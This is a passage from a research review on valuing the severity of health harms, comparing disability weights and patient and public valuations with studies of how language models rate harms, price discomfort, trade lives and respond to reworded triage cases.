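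The rewriting also changed the order of some harms. In the 2010 weights, a treated spinal cord injury below the neck was less bad than mild diarrhoea (0.061), and complete deafness was slightly less bad than mild hearing loss with ringing in the ears (0.038). Blindness was about six times as bad as deafness. In the 2013 weights, deafness was slightly worse than blindness, although the uncertainty intervals overlap.

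Some rise was justified, because the researchers added facts to the description and not just vivid wording. But most adults presumably know that deafness makes conversation difficult, and their choices barely reflected this until the description included it. People judging from short descriptions seem to weigh what they read and add little from what they already know.

Shorter descriptions can also leave out the wrong things or include too much. Haagsma and colleagues found that profound intellectual disability got a lower weight (0.213) than chronic back pain with leg pain (0.395). They suggest that the descriptions were too brief, or that respondents didn't think of intellectual disability as ill health. Trigeminal neuralgia, which causes sudden stabbing pains in the face, got 0.068, less than haemorrhoids at 0.109. The attacks are usually brief, which might justify a low weight, but nobody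 knows whether respondents reasoned that way. The descriptions of drug dependence did name the cause, and the researchers suspect that this raised the weights, partly because respondents disapproved of the drug use.

### Where patients and the public differ

Health economists often use a questionnaire called the EQ-5D-5L, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at five levels. For *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (2017), Devlin, Shah and colleagues asked 996 members of the English public to value health states described by the questionnaire. In a time trade-off, someone imagines living for ten years in a given state and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is five, the state's value is five divided by ten, or 0.5.

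If someone would rather die now than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten years of full health to both lives, which allows values as low as −1. The worst state on the questionnaire was valued at −0.285, so people on average thought it worse than death. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, based on interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023, puts the same state at −0.567. Disability weights stop at 1, so on that scale neither value would count as worse than death.

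Patients usually place a higher value on their own health than the public places on the same state from a description, according to *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?* (Elliott and Tsuchiya, 2022). The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the kind of health problem, how severe it is, where researchers find the patients, and how they ask the question.

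In Elliott and Tsuchiya's own figures, people with serious pain, or with serious anxiety or depression, rated the problem as less bad than others did, which is the usual direction. People with severe or extreme pain valued a year with extreme pain at 0.23 below a year in full health, while similar people without such pain valued it at 0.38 below. People with serious anxiety or depression put the loss from extreme anxiety or depression at 0.28, and those without put it at 0.47. Neither difference was statistically significant, and each group of sufferers had fewer than sixty people.

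Diabetes shows a gap in the opposite direction. Huber, Vogelmann and Leidl (2018), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, studied 3,739 Germans who reported no problems on any part of the questionnaire, a state that most public value sets put at a perfect 1. These people rated their own health at an average of 91.9 out of 100. After adjusting for age, weight and other differences, diabetes lowered the rating by 8.4 points, heart disease by 6.2, and muscle or joint disease by 3.4. Only 44 people had diabetes and 23 had heart disease, and a rating out of 100 isn't equivalent to a time trade-off. Still, patients seem to notice harms that the questionnaire's five topics miss, and the public can't value harms that the description leaves out.

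### Why they differ, and who should judge

There are at least three explanations for the usual gap, and they disagree about who is making the mistake.

Two of the explanations are that the public may not foresee how far people adapt to ill health, or may focus too narrowly on what they lose. Either mistake would make the public value states of ill health too low. Describing a state only by its symptoms and limitations probably encourages the narrow focus.

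The third explanation is that patients have lowered their expectations. Someone with chronic pain may call a day good that they would have called dreadful five years earlier. In that case, the patient's higher value understates the harm.

A time trade-off only partly separates these explanations. Using the word "good" more generously shouldn't affect how many years of life patients would give up for full health. But a patient who has forgotten what full health was like, or no longer wants what it would make possible, might give up fewer years, and that answer would look the same as one from a patient who had adapted successfully.

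In the surveys for the 2013 weights, some respondents imagined that both states in a pair would last a week, and others that both would last a lifetime. People can get used to some conditions over a lifetime but not over a week, so respondents who allowed for adaptation should have rated those conditions as relatively milder in the lifetime version. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.981 across 108 states. Salomon and colleagues treat this as support for multiplying severity by time. It also suggests that respondents made little allowance for adaptation, or assumed that people adapt to most conditions about equally well.

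It is still unclear who should judge how bad a condition is. Patients comparing two conditions have usually experienced only one. Members of the public have often experienced neither, though some health bodies think their values may be more objective across diseases. Professionals have seen more conditions than either group, but emergency nurses' ratings of their patients' pain are a reason for caution about professionals' judgments. Sweden's benefits agency prefers patients' valuations of their own health, but the country also has a value set based on imagined states.

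### Better information or different opinions

Elliott and Tsuchiya argue that whose values to use depends on why patients answer differently from other people. If the only difference is that patients know more, that is a good reason to use their values. If patients also want different things, using only their values ignores everyone else's preferences, which needs a stronger justification.

To tell differences in knowledge from differences in opinion, the researchers looked at how people with one kind of health problem value another kind. Someone with depression probably knows more than other people about depression, but has no obvious reason to know more about pain. If people with depression also value pain differently, that difference is more likely to be one of opinion.

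The data came from a British internet panel, whose members each made ten choices between imaginary lives that differed in health and length. The researchers compared 59 people who had severe or extreme anxiety or depression with 130 who did not but were similar in age, sex, marital status and education. The table shows how much value each group thought pain took from a year of life, where 1 is the value of a year in full health.

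| Pain or discomfort | With serious anxiety or depression | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 0.389 | 0.001 | 0.388 |
| Moderate | 0.319 | 0.028 | 0.291 |
| Severe | 0.561 | 0.218 | 0.343 |
| Extreme | 0.640 | 0.384 | 0.256 |

People with serious anxiety or depression thought every level of pain was worse than other people did. Elliott and Tsuchiya take this as a sign that people differ in their opinions as well as their information. Adaptation would predict the opposite. Perhaps people care more about avoiding pain when they are already miserable.

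The evidence is fairly weak. About a quarter of the people with serious anxiety or depression also had severe or extreme pain, compared with 5% of the others, so some of them may have known more about pain. Of the study's 32 comparisons between one kind of problem and another, two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Taking respondents' own health into account didn't improve the fit of the statistical model, and slight pain oddly came out worse than moderate pain.

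If opinions do differ, more testimony won't remove the whole difference. A judge who had read everything that patients and healthy people ever wrote about pain would still have to decide whose preferences to use.

### Putting the questions to a language model

A limited search found no study that gives a language model these paired comparisons, the questions about health programmes or a time trade-off. A few studies come close. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted how 50 simulated cancer patients would choose between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. That tests whether a model can work out what a particular patient wants, not whether it can judge how bad a state of health is. Etli, Kartal and Aşırdizer (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Calculate Disability Rates?*, compared three models with experts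 on legal disability ratings, which depend on official tables. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, had a model choose between whole life stories.

Researchers could easily give a model the survey questions, but high agreement with the published weights might show only that it had memorised them. A methods paper from the WHO (2017) prints the study's descriptions and a list of weights, and both may well be in the training text. Researchers could avoid this problem by writing new descriptions of conditions that aren't on the list, such as cluster headache, and collecting new answers from the public and from patients. They could also write each description twice, with and without an obvious consequence such as isolation, to see whether a model supplies what the public left out.

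## How closely models' valuations match people's

Most comparisons between models and people use easier questions than the disability-weight surveys, and the easiest are about single words. Psychologists have spent decades collecting ratings of how happy, frightening or disgusting people find particular words, so models' ratings can be compared with these.

Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, gave five models words and pictures that people had already rated. Each model rated every set twenty times, to simulate twenty participants. GPT-4o's average ratings of words for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with people's. Agreement was lowest for arousal (how strongly something stirs people up, pleasantly or unpleasantly), with correlations of 0.59 to 0.81 depending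 on the model and the material. This is a little worrying, because intensity is a large part of severity. The human ratings were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Models do much worse when nobody tells them what to look for. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models in two ways. In one test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how closely each word relates to emotion, morality, touch or sound. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.87 between two groups of people. Larger models did better. The researchers examined two small models from Google's Gemma 3 family more closely and found that their ratings were furthest from people's on the senses. This fits a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, in which models matched human ratings less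 well on sensation and movement than on other scales.

In the other test, the models listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers had a language model sort the answers into sensation and movement, feelings and other internal states, social content, and word associations, then checked whether models and people drew on the same kinds of content for the same nouns. The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were no closer to people. The choice of nouns doesn't explain the difference between the tests, because on the 93 nouns that appeared in both, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing.

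When asked about bereavement, a model might therefore offer "loss" and "mourning" where a person would mention an empty house. This could affect how models weigh harms, because people seldom ask them to rate severity. People ask questions such as which treatment a clinic should fund, and the model has to consider the pain without being prompted. But listing associations is very different from deciding which treatment to fund, so the result is mainly a reason to test models on decisions.

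*UtilityBench* (2026) comes closer to that by measuring judgements of how serious the consequences of different mistakes would be. Twenty-five people and several runs of language models judged 1,500 cases by best–worst scaling, in which a judge picks the most and least serious cases from a small set. The people's and models' rankings had a correlation of 0.71. Agreement rose when the researchers pooled more judgements from either group, so some of the remaining disagreement was probably noise. However, the comparison covers only the order of the cases, not how far apart they are in seriousness.

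### Choosing between whole lives

Abdel Haq and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model can judge how large harms are as well as rank them. They wanted to know how much income people would give up for a longer life, or for one with less hardship at work. Asking directly tends to produce poor answers, so they showed people pairs of short biographies and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. In one sample story, Mia tours with her brothers' folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis.

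The researchers started from 28 such stories and varied the details at random. The main character died at any age from 60 to 90, and household income was up to a third above or below a typical figure for the job. Some versions included a sentence about hardship at work, such as Mia's lack of privacy on the road and arguments with her siblings. After weighting to match the US population, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people. They gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and told it to answer as an adult American. It answered every pair twice, once immediately and once after reasoning.

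A model could do well on a test like this by remembering published results, as it might with disability weights. But it could not have copied its answers from this survey. A research assistant had written the stories by early November 2022, before language models were in wide use, and the team collected the model's answers before publishing either the survey or its results. The model could still have drawn on the many other things economists have written about what people will pay for a longer life, though it would have had to apply that knowledge to Mia's case.

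| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Same choice as that person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Same choice when asked again | 74% | 92% | 94% |
| Value of a longer life, compared with people's | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Cost of hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 32% lower | 75% higher |

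GPT-5.4 was a better guide than another American to what a randomly chosen American would prefer. One reason is that people are inconsistent. A quarter of them switched their choice when they saw the same pair again about four weeks later. Another reason is that people have different tastes, while the model can give the most common answer.

Abdel Haq and colleagues separate these effects with a simple calculation. They treat people as choosing at random 30% of the time, and GPT-5.4, when answering immediately, as doing so 9% of the time. With the noise removed, an average of 80% of people would prefer one life in a pair and 20% the other. If the model always knew which life the majority preferred, its correlation with a random person should be:

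0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) ≈ 0.38

The first number is how often people don't choose at random, the second is how often the model doesn't, and the bracket is the majority's lead. The actual correlation was 0.33, or about 86% of the maximum. The researchers conclude that the model worked out the majority's preference in 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasoned first. Their calculation assumes that it guessed in the remaining pairs and that half of those guesses were right. Each estimate has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could be 65% or 100% rather than 86%.

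The valuations are more relevant to weighing harms. GPT-5.4's immediate valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were both within 50% of people's. Its valuations of the 28 underlying stories, each taken as a whole with its details about marriage, friends and careers, were even closer. On average, when people valued one story at 20% more income than another, the model's valuation was also about 20% higher.

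But a model can be within 50% of people's valuation of each of two things and still be far off on how they compare. Relative to income, GPT-5.4 valued a longer life at 1.44 times what people did and hardship at work at 0.68 times, so it gave longevity about twice as much weight relative to hardship as people did (1.44 / 0.68 = 2.1). When it reasoned first, it overvalued both relative to income, but their ratio was only about 1.3 times people's. The hardship estimates are imprecise, so the true ratios could be quite different. Still, someone choosing between a treatment that prolongs life and one that makes life easier needs that ratio, and the choice may not involve income.

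The order of the two stories affected both people and the model, though it should make no difference. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, the effect was about five times as strong as in people and in the opposite direction. The researchers randomised the order and adjusted for it, so it shouldn't have distorted the averages much, but a user who asks only once gets an answer without that adjustment.

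### Discomfort priced in money

In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) put a price on discomfort more directly. They told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept money for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. By varying the payment from €0.10 to €1,000, they found the amount at which each model accepted half the time. The table shows two of these prices. The last column divides one by the other to give the hours of waiting that the model treated as equivalent to a shock at half the user's pain tolerance.

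| Model | One hour's wait | Shock at half of tolerance | Shock in hours of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €4.77 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €1.33 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.07 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.86 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €148.74 | 28 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | over €1,000 | over 125 |

The models disagree even about whether the shock or the wait is worse. Claude and DeepSeek treated an hour in a waiting room as worse than the shock, while GPT-4o treated the shock as worse than a whole day of waiting. Neither view is absurd, since a shock may be over in a second, but they can't both be close to what most people think. The researchers collected no human answers, so the experiment can't show which is closer.

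Some of the other answers are hard to defend on any view. Llama and Gemini accepted about €1 for a wait of up to five hours. Several models turned down large sums that required no wait, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious, as people can be of free money too. Letting the models reason first mostly removed this problem.

The prices also changed with details that shouldn't matter. When the user asked for help in the first person, GPT-4o's price for an hour's wait fell from €5.32 to €2.49. Llama's price was €0.96 in English and over €1,000 in Chinese. Gemini accepted or rejected one offer depending on a single space in the prompt. These are old models, and newer ones may well be steadier, but *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) reports that models still differ substantially in how consistent their answers are when the wording changes.

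It also found that models' compensation figures for an hour's delay varied by country. Some of this variation is reasonable, because wages and living costs differ, but it makes money an unreliable measure of severity, since being poor doesn't make an hour of pain milder.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar problem with hotel rooms in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, though they had human figures for comparison. Models generally paid more than people for extras such as a harbour view. They paid less if the user was a student on a budget, and more if an employer was paying. That is good behaviour in a travel assistant, but it means that a price reflects who is paying as well as how much the user would enjoy the view. Comparing two discomforts for the same user, as in the last column of the table, at least avoids this problem.

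### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely discussed valuations of this kind are of human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They placed the outcomes on a scale much as the disability-weight researchers did, treating a nearly even split as a sign that two outcomes are close in value. The splits came from one model giving different answers when the researchers repeated a question or swapped the options, whereas in the health surveys they came from people disagreeing with each other.

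The larger models' preferences were surprisingly coherent. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. But a model could consistently rank a stubbed toe as worse than a stroke, so coherent preferences aren't necessarily accurate.

Mazeika and colleagues then estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for one life in another. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued lives in Pakistan above those in China and lives in China above those in the United States. When asked directly, models deny ranking people this way.

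These figures come from curves fitted to many choices. The method assumes that the value of saving N people from one country is:

value = a + b × ln(N)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the number saved adds the same amount to the value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1 for both countries, while a is 0 for Americans and 2.3 for Japanese people. Saving one Japanese person then has a value of 2.3. Saving N Americans has the same value when ln(N) = 2.3, so the exchange rate is about 10 Americans to one Japanese person. If a were 1.4 for Japanese people, the rate would be about 4 to one. A modest change in how often a model picks one option can therefore produce a very large change in the exchange rate.

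Critics soon found that the results depended heavily on the question's wording. The original question presents two descriptions as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model prefers, so it is unclear what happens to the people in the other option. When one critic reran the test with clearer wording, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. When others let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it consistently treated lives as equal regardless of nationality. One of the original researchers also said that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one-to-one.

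There may still have been some bias. Plenty of people who say that all lives are equal give more to victims in their own country, and a forced choice might reveal a similar inconsistency in a model. The pattern also doesn't seem to be limited to GPT-4o. The pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* and found only one, Grok 4 Fast, that valued lives roughly equally across race and sex. But that test used the same kind of question, so it is open to the same objections.

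*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection on a larger scale by asking five models to make the same choices with no context and while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of the categories stayed the same, but the order within a category often changed. The median shift in exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. With a shift of that size, a model that traded four lives in one region for one in another when writing an essay might trade ten when writing a news article.

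A related test by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that stronger models are no steadier than weaker ones. When the models ranked countries on traits such as culture and life expectancy, the context affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 most and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, least.

These models seem to rank broad kinds of outcome fairly consistently by how bad they are, but they don't seem to apply a fixed ratio when weighing lives in one place against lives in another. If lives should count equally everywhere, the lack of a fixed ratio may be reassuring, because a bias that disappears when the question is clear is easier to avoid than a settled one. It also means that a single set of questions is not a reliable measure of how a model values a harm.

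### Spotting the harm in the first place

In all of these tests, the researchers had already picked out what the model should weigh. In a real request, the model may have to find it among other details. For example, a long email about a family holiday might mention in passing that the grandmother has stopped taking her heart medication.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how well six models notice the morally relevant features of a situation. In their first experiment, models and members of the public read 12 moral dilemmas from earlier research. They listed the relevant features, divided 100 points between them by importance and explained why each one mattered. They also reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs, without being told to look for a model's answer. Four of the six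 models did significantly better than the public at finding the relevant features, and none did significantly worse than the public on any measure.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek were significantly worse than the public at finding the relevant facts. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important each fact was. Based on its score for finding these facts, Claude would win about 41% of comparisons with the human answer, where 50% would be a tie. No model was significantly worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, included as a further comparison, were no better than the public at any of these tasks.

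The human answers were better than typical ones because the researchers had picked the best of several for each story. They had done the same in the first experiment, though, so this can't fully explain why the models fell behind in the second. The models may also have done worse because the new stories contained distracting details, or because no model could have seen those stories in training, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured which answers readers preferred, which may have depended partly on style.

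All six models are well out of date, and three of them matched the public even on the harder stories. The complaint about how researchers test models has probably aged better. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found only one that made a model extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information. Nearly all the others highlighted those details in advance. A model that passes such tests may be good at weighing harms that someone points out, but still miss the most important one when no one does.

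This resembles the result for abstract nouns, where models could say roughly how emotional a word was when asked, but mentioned feelings less often than people did when not asked about them. The two experiments are too different for one to confirm the other, but both suggest that models perform best when asked for a severity rating.

### Matching the average person

A model that perfectly matched the human answers in these studies would match people in general, most of whom have not suffered the harm in question. Suppose that 2% of survey respondents have had cluster headaches and rate them 95 out of 100, while everyone else rates them 60. The average is 0.02 × 95 + 0.98 × 60 = 60.7. A model that gave this rating would match the public average but be about 34 points below those who have had the headaches.

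A model can also agree closely with experts overall while getting a particular trade-off wrong. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five models judge how well imaginary people with type 1 diabetes were controlling their blood sugar. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones with an index based on clinicians' preferences. But when the researchers altered the cases slightly, they found that some models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index. Most cases differ in several ways at once, so the overall correlation can stay high despite such an error.

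Describing each respondent to GPT-5.4 changed its choices but didn't make them match that person's meaningfully better. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave the model each respondent's age, sex and family situation, and in another version their attitudes as well, including whether they would rather die than live with debilitating pain. The researchers point out that much of the text models learn from contains little information about who wrote it. Someone's attitude to pain doesn't show what pain they have lived through, so models might still do better with a detailed account of the person's illness.

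The range of harms is narrow too. Everyone in the life stories lives to at least 60, and their hardships at work are things like stress, irregular hours and career setbacks. The electric shocks never exceed what the user has agreed to tolerate. Researchers have good reasons for these choices, because most people can imagine a stressful job, but few could say what they would accept in exchange for a year of cluster headaches. Still, the close agreement on life stories is evidence only about ordinary troubles and may not extend to the worst ones.

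Some evidence suggests that models underestimate extremes. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) compared four models' predictions of life satisfaction with people's own ratings in different countries. After adjustment for factors such as income, health and employment, countries' average ratings ranged from 2.1 points below the norm to 1.0 above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the norm. Their predictions for Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest adjusted ratings, were only modestly below average.

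This evidence concerns life satisfaction rather than pain, and it comes from old models. If current models understate differences at the severe end of the pain scale in the same way, they could get most everyday comparisons about right but still rate the worst pains too close to moderate ones. A clinic that asked such a model how many kidney-stone patients should count as much as one cluster-headache patient might get an answer of two when the correct answer was ten.

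## Severity ratings when the same harm is reworded

A model could rate harms about right on average and still rate a particular harm higher when someone describes it with more feeling. To test for this, researchers describe the same event in two ways, ask a model to rate its severity each time, and compare the ratings. If the facts are the same in both versions, any consistent difference comes from the wording.

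Rewording a harm without changing the facts is difficult because vivid wording often carries information, as Thomas's comparison of cluster headache to a knife in the eye did. In a fair comparison, two descriptions of a burned hand would give the same depth of burn, duration of pain and amount of missed work, and differ only in style. Even one extra word can add information, since a patient who reports "really bad" pain has reported more pain than one who reports "bad" pain.

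In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues told a language model to rewrite 60 medical cases in a patient's voice without adding or removing facts. A doctor compared each rewrite with the original and found that eight had changed the content or how urgent the case seemed. For example, one added "I don't have labs", and four softened signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight. Without that check, they would have mistaken some changes of fact for effects of wording.

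### Five headlines for each event

*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* describes one such experiment on severity ratings. The researchers took 30 real events and 30 invented ones and wrote five headlines for each: an objective version, a version with a negative verb, a version with emotional wording and an approximate number, a positive version, and a passive restatement. Four Chinese language models rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was, both on five-point scales.

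The table shows how far the severity ratings moved from those for the objective headline. Giving the models the article as well as the headline reduced the bias by 54% to 80%. The last column applies each model's reduction to its emotional shift.

| Model | Emotional wording and approximate number | Positive wording | Gap between the two | Emotional shift left with the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
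| DeepSeek | +0.65 | −0.47 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Dots | +0.88 | −0.52 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| LongCat | +0.71 | −0.34 | 1.05 | 0.26 |
| MiMo | +0.76 | −0.47 | 1.23 | 0.35 |

The approximate number may account for part of the emotional shift. A model that reads "nearly a hundred injured" instead of "87 injured", with no other information, should probably rate the event slightly higher, whatever the tone. The researchers also tested 29 pairs of headlines that news outlets had published, one objective and one manipulative. The manipulative headlines raised severity ratings by only 0.19 to 0.54 points, so the headlines written for the experiment may overstate the usual effect.

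When a model is given only the headline, strong wording may be a fair clue to severity. An article supplies the facts, which makes that clue unnecessary and could explain why the shift shrinks. But the shift might also shrink just because calmer text surrounds the one emotional line. Either way, the 0.16 to 0.35 points that remain are harder to justify.

All four models also rated the emotional headlines as more misleading than the objective ones. They apparently detected the slant, but they didn't fully correct for it when judging the event.

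The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives no confidence intervals that account for differences between events. An average shift of 0.7 points could mean a shift of 0.7 for every event, or 1.4 for half of them and none for the rest. The models gave more than 16,000 answers, but repeated answers about the same 60 events reveal little about how much ratings of other events would shift.

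The experiment doesn't show whether people would react less strongly. Twenty people rated headlines about the 30 real events, and the negative verb raised their ratings by 0.76 points, but these ratings appear to measure how misleading the headlines were, not how severe the events were.

### When wording reverses the order

In the rating formula, wording puts two harms in the wrong order when it changes their ratings by more than their difference in severity does. For example, if Dots would rate one event 3.0 and a worse one 3.5 when both have objective headlines, an emotional headline for the milder event would raise its rating to 3.88 and reverse the order. To rule out a reversal, the two objective ratings must differ by more than 0.65 points for DeepSeek and more than 0.88 for Dots.

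If the worse event also has a positive headline, the necessary gap grows to between 1.05 and 1.40 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the distance from 1 to 5. When the article is included, an emotional headline alone could reverse the order only if the ratings were within about 0.16 to 0.35 points of each other. These figures are averages, so the necessary gap would vary between pairs.

Converting these gaps into differences in true severity requires b, the number of rating points a model adds for each point of severity. The experiment had no independent measure of severity from which to estimate b. If true severity runs from 0 to 10 and a model spreads its ratings evenly from 1 to 5, b is 0.4, and a shift of 0.88 corresponds to 0.88 / 0.4 = 2.2 points of severity. If the ratings run only from 2 to 4, b is 0.2 and the same shift corresponds to 4.4 points. When a model understates extremes,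 a rewording that shifts its ratings by a given amount therefore causes a larger error in severity.

### Why emotional prompts barely change exam scores

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects of emotional language. They put a short sentence such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed, even when they strengthened "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid". The effects varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

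These results don't contradict the headline experiment, because the added sentences expressed the user's feelings about the question or the assistant, while the headlines described the harm itself. Those feelings can be strong even when the harm is minor, as when someone is terrified of giving a wrong answer about a mild rash.

Accuracy can also hide a change that a rating would reveal. If an emotional sentence lowers a model's probability for the correct diagnosis from 80% to 65% and raises it for a wrong one from 20% to 35%, the model still picks the correct diagnosis and its score stays the same. A severity rating has no such margin to absorb the shift, and a headline doesn't determine whether an event is a 3 or a 4 the way symptoms can determine a diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues warn that emotion may matter more where correctness isn't the only measure, and they cite an earlier study in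 which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish unfair behaviour more harshly.

In a further test, the researchers paraphrased school maths problems instead of just adding a sentence. Accuracy fell from about 94% or 95% to between 87% and 93%, depending on the model and the emotion, so paraphrasing lowered accuracy more than emotion did. An experiment on severity should include a version that is reworded but no more vivid, because otherwise a model that reacts to any rewording will seem to react to vividness.

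### Dramatic and hesitant patients

Medical triage, deciding who needs care and how soon, is a more practical test of severity judgements. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five older models with ten doctors. They took patients' messages and added either words such as "really" and "very" or hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". They also swapped the patient's gender in a larger set of cases. The doctors and models then decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

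The table shows how much, in percentage points, each rewording changed accuracy on whether the patient should see a clinician. It includes only cases where most doctors gave the same recommendation for both versions.

| | Intensifiers added | Hedges added | Gender swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −8.1 | −9.4 | −3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −21.4 | −21.8 | −23.1 |
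| MedGemma-27B | +0.6 | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −15.7 | −19.9 | −13.8 |

The other two columns cast doubt on what looks like strong evidence that dramatic wording misleads models. Hedges, which make a message less dramatic, lowered accuracy about as much as intensifiers did. For DeepSeek and Qwen, swapping the patient's gender lowered it nearly as much or more, so these models seem to react to almost any rewriting. Tone is more likely to have a real effect on GPT-4o, although the gender test used a wider range of cases. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model became more cautious or less. In general, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and rewording often made this worse.

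The doctors appeared steady partly because the researchers left out cases where the doctors' majority answer changed. These made up 9% to 26% of the cases with altered tone, depending on the wording and the decision. On all the messages from a Reddit medical forum, intensifiers lowered doctors' accuracy in decisions about visits from 90.9% to 85.7%, and lowered GPT-4o's more, from 94.5% to 78.5%. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that language style changed models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'.

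The rewordings were mild and sometimes clumsy. One patient's message became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze". A more vivid description, such as a knife turning in the eye, might have a larger or more consistent effect.

Newer models may be less affected by rewording. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same 60 cases written once as organised notes and once in a patient's voice. When the models answered freely, 80.6% of their recommendations were acceptable for the notes and 78.7% for the patient's version. But the researchers wanted the rewrites to sound natural, not dramatic, so this is evidence more about informal language than about vivid language.

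### Grave harms described calmly

A triage system that is swayed by how patients describe their symptoms could waste a doctor's time on a dramatic account or, worse, let a patient die by underrating a calm one. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested for a similar problem in a consumer health service from OpenAI. In half the versions of each case, the patient added that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

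In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of conversations with this remark and 3.3% of those without it, mostly towards less urgent care. In clear cases that required a doctor within 48 hours, the service recommended too little care in 13.4% of conversations with the remark and 17.9% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. So the remark affected close calls, but there is no sign that it made the service miss serious illness. The remark is also weak evidence of severity, because relatives can sometimes see how ill a person is, so a cleaner test would have the patient describe the same symptoms in a flatter tone.

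Some emergencies sound mild even when the patient describes them fully. The service sent patients with a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis or a torn aorta to the emergency department in all 128 conversations. With worsening asthma or early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 conversations. In the asthma cases, it often cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. These illnesses differ in their facts as well as in how alarming they sound, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of wording, but it shows that a model can have all the relevant facts and still give too much weight to the reassuring ones.

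The required form of the answer may matter more than the wording of the question. In a similar asthma case by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 trials when it answered freely, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to choose a letter from A to D. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in all 25 free answers and none of the lettered ones. The effect reversed on the original asthma and diabetes cases, where six models fell short of the emergency level in 50% of free answers and 17% of lettered ones. The free answers that fell short all recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A model's severity rating may similarly differ from what it would tell someone in conversation, and the headline experiment collected only ratings.

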